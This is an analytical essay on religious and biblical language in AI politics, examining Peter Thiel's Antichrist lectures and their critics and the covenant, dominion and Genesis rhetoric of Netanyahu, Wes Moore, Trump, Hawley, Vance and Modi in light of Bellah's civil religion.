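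In November 2025 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay on four works of fiction, in First Things. It mentions AI only as one of the fears of the age and in a comparison with a comic-book superhero. Fortune (2026) described a closed-door talk Thiel gave in Paris early the next year about the "end of modernity". In March 2026 he took his Antichrist lectures to Rome, where Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous", according to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026). He gave four more that autumn in Nashville. A VisuNews reporter who attended the last two thought he was "hedging his bets" about who the Antichrist might be (*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, 2026).

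Thiel's second essay with Wolfe, published in First Things in July 2026, argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and hinted that his old university colleague Hans Küng resembled the Antichrist. Küng had proposed a "world ethos" that all religions could share. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of things that frighten young people.

Press summaries gave a different impression of the essay. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that it portrays a leader who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes" and uses fears about AI to justify his authority. Thiel and Wolfe describe no such regimes in the essay, and the word "legionnaire", which Lichtenberg puts at the centre of Thiel's thinking, comes from the San Francisco lectures. The 2024 interview and the 2025 recordings are better starting points for disputing Thiel's views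 on AI.

### From catastrophe to the Antichrist

Thiel has never set out the whole argument in order, but the interview and the recordings together supply every step.

1. Technology has made a global catastrophe possible. In 1900, Thiel told Robinson, people "were not yet scared of apocalyptic weapons". Since 1945 they have had reason to be.
2. Fear of catastrophe makes people want protection. Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3. When the alternative is total destruction, he says, the slogan "gets you way more than it would have in 1750".
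3. Only a world government seems able to give them that protection. Thiel borrows this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that some technologies may call for global governance and very effective policing. To stop anyone anywhere from programming a dangerous AI, Thiel says, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. Such a government would be the Antichrist's rule. It would have no rival, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go.
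5. People who press for global limits on AI are therefore helping to build it. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel named Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg in his second San Francisco lecture as legionnaires who "argue for world government to stop science".

Thiel's argument doesn't require supporters of AI regulation to be wicked. He told Robinson that the Antichrist would probably look like a great humanitarian, perhaps even an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people who worry about AI belong to it.

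He also thinks that stopping technology is dangerous even without a world state. He told Robinson that dangerous technologies may be bad, but a society with zero growth is worse. If the economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people become nastier and politics more totalitarian. In his view, then, countries could not avoid the danger by each slowing down on their own.

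Thiel wants people to look for a way to avoid both disasters. He says they should worry about both, but more about the Antichrist, because hardly anyone worries about it. He gives few details about how to avoid them. In San Francisco he refused to offer a "systematic formula" and told his listeners to think for themselves.

### Solovyov, Girard and Schmitt

The plot comes from a short story about the Antichrist that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov wrote in 1900. His villain is a gifted philanthropist who believes in God but loves himself more. He writes a best-seller called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, gains an empire, and calls a council at which he offers Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants what each church has always wanted. Most of them accept. Then Elder John, who leads the Orthodox remnant, asks him what he believes about Christ, and the emperor has no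 answer.

Thiel admires the story but thinks it has a plot hole, which he also finds in *Lord of the World*, a slightly later novel by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. Neither writer explains how the Antichrist could take over the whole world. He gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards, and people submit. Thiel argues that since the atomic bomb made it possible for humanity to destroy itself, a would-be ruler only has to describe that danger and offer to remove it.

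René Girard, the French thinker who taught Thiel at Stanford, argued that people copy one another's desires, become rivals for the same things, and restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. In his view, scapegoating has worked less and less well since the Gospels showed that the victim was innocent, while weapons have grown more destructive. He also imagined an Antichrist who boasts of delivering the tolerance that Christianity only promised, much like the humanitarian Antichrist Thiel describes. Girard's theory of rivalry probably also helps explain Thiel's fear of stagnation, since rivals fight harder over a fixed supply.

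Thiel takes the idea that politics depends on having enemies from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933. Schmitt argued that humanity as a whole has no enemies and so cannot form a political community, and that a state claiming to act for all humanity will treat its opponents as less than human. He preferred a world of several great powers, each dominating its own region. He thought this arrangement held back a universal order, which he identified with the Antichrist. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, writes that the theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Palaver is now one of Thiel's most careful critics.

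### The danger of a world regulator

Much of Thiel's case does not depend on the Antichrist or on religious belief. In the Hoover interview, he cites Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and compares a world state to an East Germany that nobody could escape.

AI strengthens this worry because a global authority that banned everyone else from building the most powerful systems would probably keep some itself, if only to study them or catch violators. It would then have a monopoly on tools that can read every message and plan faster than any opposition. Leo XIV's complaint about a few people controlling AI applies to a regulator as much as to a company.

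When Robinson raised Leo's principle of subsidiarity, Thiel replied that it fails in practice because once people treat a danger as absolute, decisions about it move to the top and nobody consults local governments such as Palo Alto's.

Some of the proposals Thiel has in mind are severe. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs, with governments tracking sales of advanced chips and being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom imagined a society in which everyone wears a device that sends sound and video to monitors. He offered this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that such powers could lead to tyranny, but the surveillance he described is close to the policing that Thiel dreads.

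Rules can also become global without a treaty. Thiel told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in 2025 that other countries defer to American regulators of medicines and nuclear power, so a company can't simply take a rejected reactor design to Argentina.

### Does fear lead to a world state?

Thiel's main evidence that fear leads people towards world government comes from the 1940s, and it mostly counts against him. He and Wolfe cite the 1946 film *One World or None?*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's view that lasting peace required world government, and the enormous sales of Wendell Willkie's book *One World*. These show that there was demand for world government, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and no world government followed. People have feared nuclear war for the eighty years since, yet the number of sovereign states has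 multiplied, with United Nations membership growing from 51 to 193.

The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, a former bishop of Durham, recalled the nuclear fears of the 1950s when a worried listener asked him about AI. The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) quotes him as pointing out that the great powers agreed to prevent nuclear war. They did so while remaining enemies. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union could each inspect the other's bases at any time. Mutual inspection requires at least two independent governments, so it works against a world state.

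Thiel told Robinson that trade treaties "should always be negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade", because such people hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty that sceptics negotiated line by line would fit his middle way rather well.

Governments could limit AI without monitoring every computer, because inspectors could watch only the data centres where companies train the most powerful models. Thiel's fear becomes more reasonable if researchers learn to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, or if copies of finished models spread, because governments would then have to either abandon the limit or monitor far more people. So the dispute depends partly on the engineering question of how much hardware a dangerous system needs.

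Thiel also neglects another route to world power, although he and Wolfe describe it in *Voyages* when they discuss Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. Bacon's unfinished tale from the 1620s is about a hidden island with a secretive research college. The college decides which of its inventions to publish and has flying machines and submarines that no other country has. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that the man who really runs the island is the Antichrist and that an invasion of the world is coming.

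That college resembles a leading AI laboratory more than a regulator. Thiel answers that times have changed. In his opening San Francisco lecture, quoted by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been a Dr. Strangelove, a scientist doing "evil crazy science", whereas today's is a Luddite. The public has become more afraid of science since Bacon's time, but science is no less useful to a conqueror. A company or government that got far enough ahead in AI might dominate the others without frightening anyone first, and international limits on AI are one way to prevent that.

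The claim about stagnation is weaker still, because it treats limits on one technology as if they stopped all growth. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met the next year at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules, and resumed most of the work, and the biotechnology industry grew up afterwards. Nuclear power is a better example for Thiel, since heavy regulation seems to have slowed it. But he told Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet of the late 1990s and might not be enough to end stagnation. If he is right, slowing AI would hardly bring on a zero-growth society.

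### The Bible verses and the restrainer

Thiel's two main verses only partly support his argument. In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, the people who talk of peace and safety think that nothing is wrong, so on its face the verse fits those who dismiss warnings about AI better than those who give them. Thiel can reply that he expects a false peace under a world state, then destruction when the state fails and, as he told Robinson, "somehow the AI still goes mad". That sequence matches the verse but leaves out the fear that is supposed to bring the Antichrist to power. To support that part, Thiel cites Matthew 24:6, where Jesus says that his followers will hear of wars and rumours of wars and should not be alarmed. Jesus warns of false messiahs in the verse before, but he doesn't say that they will spread the rumours.

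Revelation 13 better supports linking the Antichrist with world government, since the beast has authority over every nation. But the beast also demands worship, and the man of lawlessness in 2 Thessalonians claims to be God. Solovyov kept this element, which is why Elder John asks the emperor about Christ rather than about his government. An international AI agency could be oppressive without demanding worship or claiming to be God. Thiel's definition is much looser. He told Robinson that the Antichrist can be a type, a system or a person, and in San Francisco he counted tax treaties and financial sanctions as part of an "Antichrist-like system". That definition would cover almost any effective international rule.

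Farrow, a theologian, rejects the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. He argues that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his fate there, so nobody can choose one to avoid the other. Thiel and Wolfe end *Voyages* with a Christian who answers "neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". Farrow takes this to mean that the technology entrepreneur has become the katechon, and asks why Jesus Christ plays such a small part. *Voyages* never uses the word *katechon*, so this is Farrow's interpretation, but it explains the ending well. He also asks whose prudence will guide the entrepreneurs, who do not trust one another's prudence.

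Thiel is more cautious about the katechon than Schmitt, who wrote in his notebook that he believed in it and that, as a Christian, he could find no other meaning in history. Thiel told Robinson that anti-communism played the restraining role in the Cold War. But he called the United States a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because it leads globalization and the resistance to it.

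Palaver credits Thiel with seeing this ambivalence but thinks he still hopes for a Christian ruler. In the Hoover interview, Thiel calls Mother Teresa a greater saint than Constantine, the first Christian emperor, but admits to "a preference for the Christianity of Constantine", which is evidence for Palaver's reading. But Thiel also told his San Francisco audience that he worries about any fusion of church and state, and that he hoped for more conflict between Vice President J. D. Vance and the pope, which is evidence against it.

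Palaver's most telling argument is that Thiel's favourite verse, 1 Thessalonians 5:3, counts against any power that claims to protect the world from chaos, including America. Paul warns there against exactly the security that a katechon, or restrainer, promises. Palaver also doubts that Paul wrote 2 Thessalonians, the letter in which the katechon appears. Scholars date it anywhere from the 50s to the early second century, and whichever date is right, he thinks the restrainer comes from a different tradition. He would keep the idea only to describe ordinary governments, which are not holy and limit violence by using some of their own. Palaver reads the later Girard as thinking that people who refuse to retaliate do more to hold back the worst than empires do.

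Other countries can also claim to be the katechon, the power that restrains the Antichrist. In March 2024 the World Russian People's Council, which Patriarch Kirill of Moscow chairs, called the invasion of Ukraine a holy war and Russia the katechon protecting the world from "globalism". An American who argues that his country must win the AI race because it restrains the Antichrist can answer a Russian who says the same of Russia only by comparing the two countries' conduct, and he could make that comparison without mentioning the Antichrist.

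In Rome, people who had advised popes on AI responded to Thiel. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Francis, compared Thiel's project to a "theological regime change", which seems to accuse him of trying to replace the Church's teaching from outside. In his July essay, Thiel mentions an unnamed priest who had wondered publicly whether Thiel should burn at the stake for heresy against "the liberal consensus". Thiel answers that he is only repeating what Benedict XVI said quietly.

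VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts much of Thiel's account of Benedict but defends Benedict's quietness on the subject. In 1516 the Fifth Lateran Council forbade preachers to announce a fixed time for the Antichrist's coming and called those who had done so liars. Augustine argued much earlier that recognizing the Antichrist would reveal roughly when Christ would return, which Jesus said nobody knows. The Catholic tradition isn't unanimous, since the Roman Catechism of 1566 says Jesus described the signs so that people could recognize them. Thiel is a Protestant layman and doesn't have to obey the council, but its worry about false alarms applies to anyone who places the Antichrist in this century.

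Wright calls the search for an Antichrist "a very American question" and connects it with dispensationalism, a Protestant scheme of end-times prophecy that has few followers in Britain. This describes much American preaching better than it describes Thiel, whose authorities are Russian, French and German. Thiel would find it harder to answer Wright's other point, that God made human beings responsible for the world and that this responsibility extends to "wise leadership and decisions in society". A government that limits dangerous AI could be exercising that responsibility.

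### Thiel's money

Many critics reply that the theology suits Thiel's investments. Lichtenberg calls his Antichrist a composite of everyone who would constrain his portfolio. In Arc Magazine's summary of the lectures, the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel. Cesarale and Pasquinelli see the lectures as marketing for private intelligence companies. Thiel does have interests to protect, since Palantir sells data analysis to police forces, armies and immigration authorities, and he has backed many AI companies.

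Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it. People can examine the history of nuclear weapons, the cost of enforcing a ban and the meaning of a verse in Paul without trusting him. The same objection could also be made against AI safety researchers, who get grants and attention from the fear of AI.

Thiel's inconsistency is a bigger problem for his argument. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes him conceding in San Francisco that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted" by the system he was attacking. Douthat had already suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. In his 2004 essay, written when Palantir was about a year old, Thiel proposed looking to Echelon, a secret network for sharing intercepted communications, instead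 of the United Nations. If unwitting help is enough to make someone a legionnaire, a company that builds surveillance software qualifies more easily than a writer who wants a treaty, but Thiel never explains why he counts only the writer.

Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, teasingly makes a similar point, noting that Thiel has extreme wealth, influence and the technology to help a state watch its citizens. The parody works because the signs Thiel looks for are loose enough to fit him, though it would be a poor argument if she meant it as prophecy.

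### Calling opponents legionnaires

Lichtenberg also objects that Thiel's argument shuts down debate. If the people who regulate AI are soldiers of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular regulation in good faith or tell a badly designed rule from a good one. Lichtenberg cites reports that Thiel has extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, whose openness to regulating AI would make him an unwitting helper of the Antichrist.

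Thiel told Robinson that "One world or none" leaves people with only one tolerable answer, whereas "Antichrist or Armageddon" offers two terrible ones and so makes them look for a third. This is a fair point about policies, and he does seem willing to hear unwelcome arguments. He told his San Francisco audience that he would listen to a well-reasoned case that Donald Trump is the Antichrist, though a spokesman later said Thiel doesn't believe that Trump is.

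The language works differently when Thiel applies it to people, because nothing they say or do can clear them. He expects the Antichrist's cause to look humane, so a campaigner's kindness cannot count in her favour. If she asks for a worldwide ban, she confirms his suspicion, and if she asks only for outside safety audits, she may be preparing the way for the Antichrist. In an ordinary argument about AI policy, she could respond to fears of surveillance by showing that her proposal gives no one the power to monitor private computers, and a reasonable opponent would have to drop that objection.

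Thiel's use of the Antichrist label drew Yudkowsky, who is not a Christian, into a discussion of Christian doctrine. Yudkowsky had once received funding from Thiel, and the two disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine. But in his reply to the lectures, Yudkowsky told *The Washington Post* that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

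## Covenant, dominion and national mission in politicians' speeches

Elected politicians have also used biblical language about AI, and the idea that suits them best is the covenant. A political speech that uses it tells a people that they face a choice between good conduct, which will bring prosperity, and bad conduct, which will bring ruin. It casts the speaker as a guide who can foresee both outcomes. President Lyndon Johnson used the idea in his 1965 inaugural address, which Bellah (1967) quotes in *Civil religion in America*. Johnson said the first settlers "made a covenant with this land" and "If we keep its terms, we shall flourish."

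Covenant language is conditional, so it leaves the future open and makes the audience responsible for it. By contrast, predictions of certain doom or certain success give voters no reason to act. A covenant also assumes one people with one agreement, which is harder to find for AI, because companies in a few countries build it and everyone else receives it.

### Netanyahu's two mountains

Netanyahu drew on the covenant throughout his 2023 address to the UN General Assembly. He opened with Moses and the mountains of blessing and curse, Gerizim and Ebal, and told the delegates that all humanity now faced the same choice. He applied that choice mainly to foreign policy rather than AI. The curse was Iran, against which he demanded renewed sanctions and a credible military threat. The blessing was the Abraham Accords, Israel's 2020 agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Sudan and Morocco,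 along with a peace with Saudi Arabia that he thought was close. He used a red marker on a map to show a trade corridor running from Asia through Israel to Europe, as he had used one at the same podium years earlier to show the danger of a nuclear Iran.

Netanyahu said that whether the future proved a blessing or a curse would "also depend on how we address" AI. He said humanity had taken centuries to adapt to farming and decades to industry, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. He warned of damage to democracy, manipulation, lost jobs, crime and hacking, then of wars driven by AI, and finally of the possibility that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". After describing his hopes for medicine, energy and food, he returned to Moses and closed by wishing to stop a nuclear Iran, bring about a new Middle East, and avoid the perils of AI "by combining the forces of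 human and machine intelligence".

Netanyahu's reference to Moses ranks AI alongside war and peace, in a speech that would have worked without AI. It also rules out fatalism, since the outcome depends on what people do. But it adds nothing to his claims about the technology. Without it, the AI passage would still contain the same dangers, hopes and timetable, and Netanyahu himself switched halfway through to speaking of an AI utopia and an AI dystopia.

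Netanyahu left out part of the biblical covenant, the fifteen chapters of law between the two mountains of Deuteronomy 11 and the ceremony of curses in chapter 27. These laws forbid a king to amass horses, silver and gold (17:16-17) and require anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off (22:8). The curses in chapter 27 fall on particular acts, such as moving a neighbour's boundary stone or leading a blind person astray. An Israelite could therefore tell whether he had kept the covenant. Netanyahu asked world leaders to act quickly, together and "in a responsible and ethical way", but he proposed no rule for AI, no body to apply one and no penalty for breaking one. He also never mentioned God, so his covenant has nobody outside it to set the terms or judge whether people have met them.

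It is just as unclear who is choosing. Netanyahu first used "we" to mean all humanity, but narrowed it to "the world's leading nations" when he came to the dangers. He then said that a handful of nations would lead the development of AI, and that Israel was already among them. At Mount Ebal the whole people answered "Amen", but most of the delegates in New York came from countries that, by Netanyahu's own account, would have little say in a choice whose results they would have to live with. The speaker guiding them also led one of the competing governments.

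Six weeks after Netanyahu's speech, 28 countries, including Israel, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It acknowledged in flat diplomatic prose that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it set no binding rules either, so scripture isn't to blame for the speech's vagueness. The covenant frame does carry its own risk, because the speaker has to know where the curse will come from. Netanyahu told the delegates that a new age of peace was dawning, and he spoke of Iran's "terror proxies" without naming Hamas. Hamas attacked Israel fifteen days after the speech.

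### Dominion over robots

Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, seems to give a clearer answer to the question of who should choose. *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money* (Curi, 2026) reported his interview with Axios on 25 November 2026, and The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) printed a fuller version of one answer on 3 December. Asked why so many people hate AI, Moore said he thought about it "actually almost in biblical terms". He said that in Genesis 1 God gave dominion over land, air and sea "to humanity, not to robots, not to agents" (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). "So I think it's about losing control," he concluded.

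The interviewer had asked about public feeling, so Moore used the verse first to explain that feeling, but also to make a claim about who has the right to rule. The verse supports that claim only indirectly, because it gives people dominion over fish, birds and every living thing, and a robot is not a living thing. A reader has to add that something people have made cannot hold an authority that God gave to people, which most believers would probably accept. A secular voter can reach the same conclusion by thinking that humans should stay in charge of machines.

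Moore used the idea to reject the argument that regulation would let China win. Curi quotes him: "This is not a question of U.S. versus China ..." This is a reasonable reply to people who think any caution helps a rival, because a machine that escapes human control would be a problem for China as well as the United States.

The "man versus machine" framing fits badly with the rest of what Moore said. In the same interview, The Christian Post reports, he blamed greed and complained of members of Congress who trade stocks and billionaires who settle matters in a quiet room, all of which are complaints about people. If a haulage company replaces a driver with software, dominion in the Genesis sense stays entirely with humans, because a human manager made the decision. "Man versus machine" puts the driver and the manager on the same side, but Moore's account of corruption requires them to be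 on opposite sides. Most disputes about AI likewise set some people against others, so "humanity" is too broad a term for them.

Moore's policies are more specific than the verse. He wants to regulate the developers of the most capable systems, hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models, limit the surveillance of workers and protect children. He does not oppose the state's use of AI. Maryland used it in 2024 to enrol 99 per cent of the children in its summer food programme automatically, and he asks that the rules for such uses be "human-led and human-driven". He has been vaguer about jobs. When reporters asked him in September about his plan for displaced workers, he called for "guardrails" and community involvement, according to WBFF's *Wes Moore says Marylanders have reason 'to be concerned' about AI* (2026). A research project by the state's innovation team had put 39.6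 per cent of Maryland's workforce in occupations at high risk of automation, though those jobs will not necessarily vanish. The idea of dominion could apply here if it included a duty of the powerful towards people whose work they make unnecessary, but Moore has not taken it that far.

Moore's language does appeal to both parties. In Sloan (2026), *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, Moore announces that Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana, will work with him on a framework for AI. A belief that people should rule over machines commits neither man to a view about taxes or trade unions, so it is a good starting point for a coalition, but it gives little guidance on what the coalition should do next.

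### What is in the name Genesis

President Donald Trump had used the name of the same biblical book a year earlier. On 24 November 2025 he signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directing the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI agents in one platform that can test hypotheses and automate research. Officials had 60 days to list at least twenty national problems, from nuclear fusion to critical materials, and 270 days to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one. Trump compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but he never explains the name, mentions God or quotes the Bible.

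The name does not add an argument to the order. Calling it the Origin Mission, which is roughly what the Greek word means, would leave every instruction unchanged. NASA gave the name Genesis to a spacecraft it launched in 2001 to collect particles from the sun, and people did not generally take that name as theology. At most, the title suggests that the government is making something new and that, as in Genesis 1, the result is good, which praises the work before it has begun. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* mocks this suggestion with its own creation story ("In the beginning, people created computers"), then argues that the department's first public challenges do not match its talk of scientific discovery. The order does list national security among its aims and national security sites among its resources, so if anything is misleading, it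 is the title rather than the text.

The order's argument is about a race for "global technology dominance". This differs from the dominion in Genesis 1, which all human beings together receive over other creatures and no nation receives over another. So Moore, a year later, was using Genesis against the kind of race that Trump had set up the Genesis Mission to win.

By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, people were arguing about money, and nobody seems to have invoked the mission's biblical name in the argument. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) credits the mission with billions of dollars in partnerships with companies. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its director, Darío Gil, had to deny that his office was diverting research funds to pay for it.

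### Hawley's covenant and its terms

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has made the most developed covenant argument about AI. He first set it out in a speech on 4 June 2026, excerpted in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026), and a longer version appeared in First Things as *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*. Hawley begins with the Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts on the *Arbella* in 1630 and, in his telling, swore to live in liberty under God's laws. He takes from their leader, John Winthrop, a distinction between moral liberty, which protects the weak, and licence, which lets the strong do as they like. He argues that AI, left to itself, will serve licence, because a few companies will gather power and wealth while everyone else loses work. He says every generation must swear the covenant again: "Ours will swear it,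 or break it, over artificial intelligence."

In a separate article, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley writes that AI is a tool, "not inherently a blessing or a curse." Despite the apparent contradiction, Netanyahu also tied the blessing and the curse to how people handle AI. Unlike Netanyahu, Hawley sets out terms for handling it.

He sets them out under three headings in First Things:

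- On labour, the law should make AI help workers instead of replacing them, give them rights over how their companies use it, and reserve some tasks for people, including dispensing medicine and arguing in court. Hawley is against replacing commercial drivers.
- On data centres, companies should have to bring their own power, protect household electricity prices and safeguard local water before they build any more.
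- On children, he wants Congress to pass the GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors from AI companions and punish companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. He worked on it after meeting parents whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0.

These terms depend on the covenant to very different degrees. A senator could vote for the GUARD Act without invoking the covenant, and requiring a rich company to pay for its own electricity is ordinary fairness. Hawley's position on labour relies more on theology. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he believes that work is a calling and that paying a man to do nothing degrades him. An economist who sees work mainly as a source of income would not find the payment degrading, so the two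 would disagree about what work is for. Hawley also gives a secular reason, citing research that ranks meaningful work beside faith and family as a source of happiness.

Hawley's history is shakier. He says that Samuel Gompers and the early labour movement argued for the eight-hour day on theological grounds, citing a man's soul and his Sabbath. Some campaigners did, but in its best-known slogan the movement demanded eight hours for work, eight for rest and eight "for what we will". That last phrase sounds closer to the freedom to do as one pleases, which Hawley, following Winthrop, rejects. Winthrop is also an awkward source for Hawley. He defined liberty in 1645, after a court had cleared him of exceeding his powers as a magistrate, and went on to say that people exercise it "in a way of subjection to authority".

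Hawley's central question is "Who decides?", and he answers that citizens do, not experts or technology companies. His example is Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000 people. Its council approved a $6 billion data centre over residents' objections, and a week later voters removed every incumbent who was up for re-election. Hawley calls this "the covenant asserting itself". But another town might vote for a data centre because it needs the tax revenue, and a state might vote for driverless lorries. Those votes also keep the covenant if it means that the people decide. If it instead means protecting workers whatever the people decide, someone other than the voters is interpreting it.

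### Leaders who draw no policy from scripture, or use none

Vice President J. D. Vance, a Catholic, has used much darker religious language than Hawley but has not used it to argue for regulation. In Lotz (2026), *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, he tells a Christian podcaster that he would not be "shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us", and that he senses the dark energy around some AI companies. His examples were a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and the use of AI for marital advice, which he called "kind of satanic". Both are private choices that no bill in Congress would regulate, and Vance has opposed "excessive regulation" of AI. He did draw a firm line when he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans must make decisions over life and death. Two popes have taken the same position, and Vance, at least as Lotz quotes him, made the point without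 mentioning demonic forces. Peter Thiel also favours light rules, but he sees the Antichrist's helpers among those who would restrain AI companies, while Vance senses something sinister in the companies themselves.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and a Hindu nationalist, gave an almost entirely secular speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, published as PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The one exception is the summit's Sanskrit theme, which he translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness for all". It echoes an old Buddhist formula in which the Buddha sends out his monks for the welfare and happiness of the many, though Modi did not mention this. He compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or help, and to satellite navigation, which suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. The second comparison makes much the same point about control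 as Moore's verse. His programme, whose initials spell MANAV, a word for "human", calls for ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty over data, wide access and lawful, verifiable AI.

Leaders of strongly religious societies don't always talk about AI in religious terms. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, spoke in Geneva on 8 July 2026 in terms of development, and allAfrica's *Kagame Says Investing in Africa's AI Solutions a Win for Everyone* (2026) reports his view that AI must benefit people everywhere, including in Africa. He co-chairs a new UN-backed commission on AI with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and said its success would depend on governments and companies working together, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister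 for AI, has warned against over-regulation by citing the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on the printing press.

### Gathering a public, or testing its loyalty

Bellah made the classic case for talking this way, arguing that Americans share a civil religion, separate from the churches, with its own sacred texts, martyrs and holidays. He started from John F. Kennedy's inaugural address, in which Kennedy mentioned God three times, at the beginning and the end, with practical matters in between. Netanyahu placed his references to Moses in the same way. Bellah noticed that presidents speak of God on solemn occasions but seldom in working messages to Congress. The Genesis order roughly follows that pattern, with a biblical title and a bureaucratic body.

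Bellah thought that such symbols could "mobilize deep levels of personal motivation" for national goals. AI policy might need that motivation, because the drawbacks of caution, such as delayed products and lost sales, are immediate, while the benefits are largely disasters that don't happen, and a government may have to remain cautious for decades. Kennedy asked for that sort of patience when he spoke of "a long twilight struggle, year in and year out". A covenant gives people a reason to carry on because it binds them to ancestors who kept it and to descendants who will inherit the result.

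Bellah's best example is Johnson's speech to Congress for a voting-rights bill on 15 March 1965, in which Johnson quoted Jesus's question about a man who gains the whole world and loses his soul. Congress passed the bill that summer. But Johnson spoke eight days after state troopers had beaten marchers in Selma, Alabama, in front of television cameras, so it is hard to tell how much the religious language added. Bellah could not have settled this with his method, which the sociologist Philip Gorski describes as close reading of presidents' speeches and rituals. Such reading gives good evidence of what presidents thought would move people, but only weak evidence of whether it did. Bellah and Hammond acknowledge in *Religion and the Legitimation of the American Republic* (1978) that some critics denied that an American civil religion existed. Bellah eventually wanted to avoid association with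 the term "civil religion", according to U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Robert Bellah's Legacy and a Lingering Question* (2013).

Bellah saw the danger from the start, writing that some Americans had fused "God, country, and flag" to attack nonconformists, and that the idea of America as a new Israel had served to justify the treatment of American Indians. If a nation has sworn a covenant, opposing a policy made in the covenant's name can look like breaking an oath. Winthrop's colony banished Roger Williams and Anne Hutchinson over their religious opinions.

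At a conference in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). A paralysed woman who wants a brain implant so that she can speak again shares a hope with transhumanists. Hawley surely doesn't think her un-American, but his sentence doesn't distinguish her hope from the transhumanism he opposes. *The American Conservative* replied that transhumanism is a fringe notion and that conservatives have been looking for an enemy to replace communism.

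By June 2026 Hawley was applying the test to his own party, which was openly divided over AI, as the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026) describes. He told Republicans in First Things that they could be the party of donors and share prices or the party of the covenant. "We cannot be both," he wrote. But a Republican senator might support driverless trucks because crashes involving large trucks kill several thousand Americans a year and he expects software to kill fewer. He may be wrong, but he is arguing about lives, and Hawley's two categories would still group him with the donors.

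Secular language can have the same effect. In PMINDIA's published text of his speech, Modi divides people into those who see fear in AI and those who see fortune, and declares that "India does not see fear in AI." That gives Indians who do fear it, or who took the comparison with nuclear power seriously, reason to wonder whether "India" includes them.

Bellah's safeguard was the belief that the nation stands under a "higher judgment", so that a covenant can condemn the person who invokes it. His model is Lincoln's second inaugural address, in which Lincoln told a North about to win the Civil War that God might have sent the war to both sides as punishment for slavery. Johnson kept some of this belief when he warned Congress that "God will not favor everything that we do." Hawley also keeps some of it, since he accuses his own party of having served money. Netanyahu, by contrast, told the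 General Assembly he was confident that AI from Israel would help all humanity, and applied the curse to others.

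## Gods, demons and salvation in the language of AI companies

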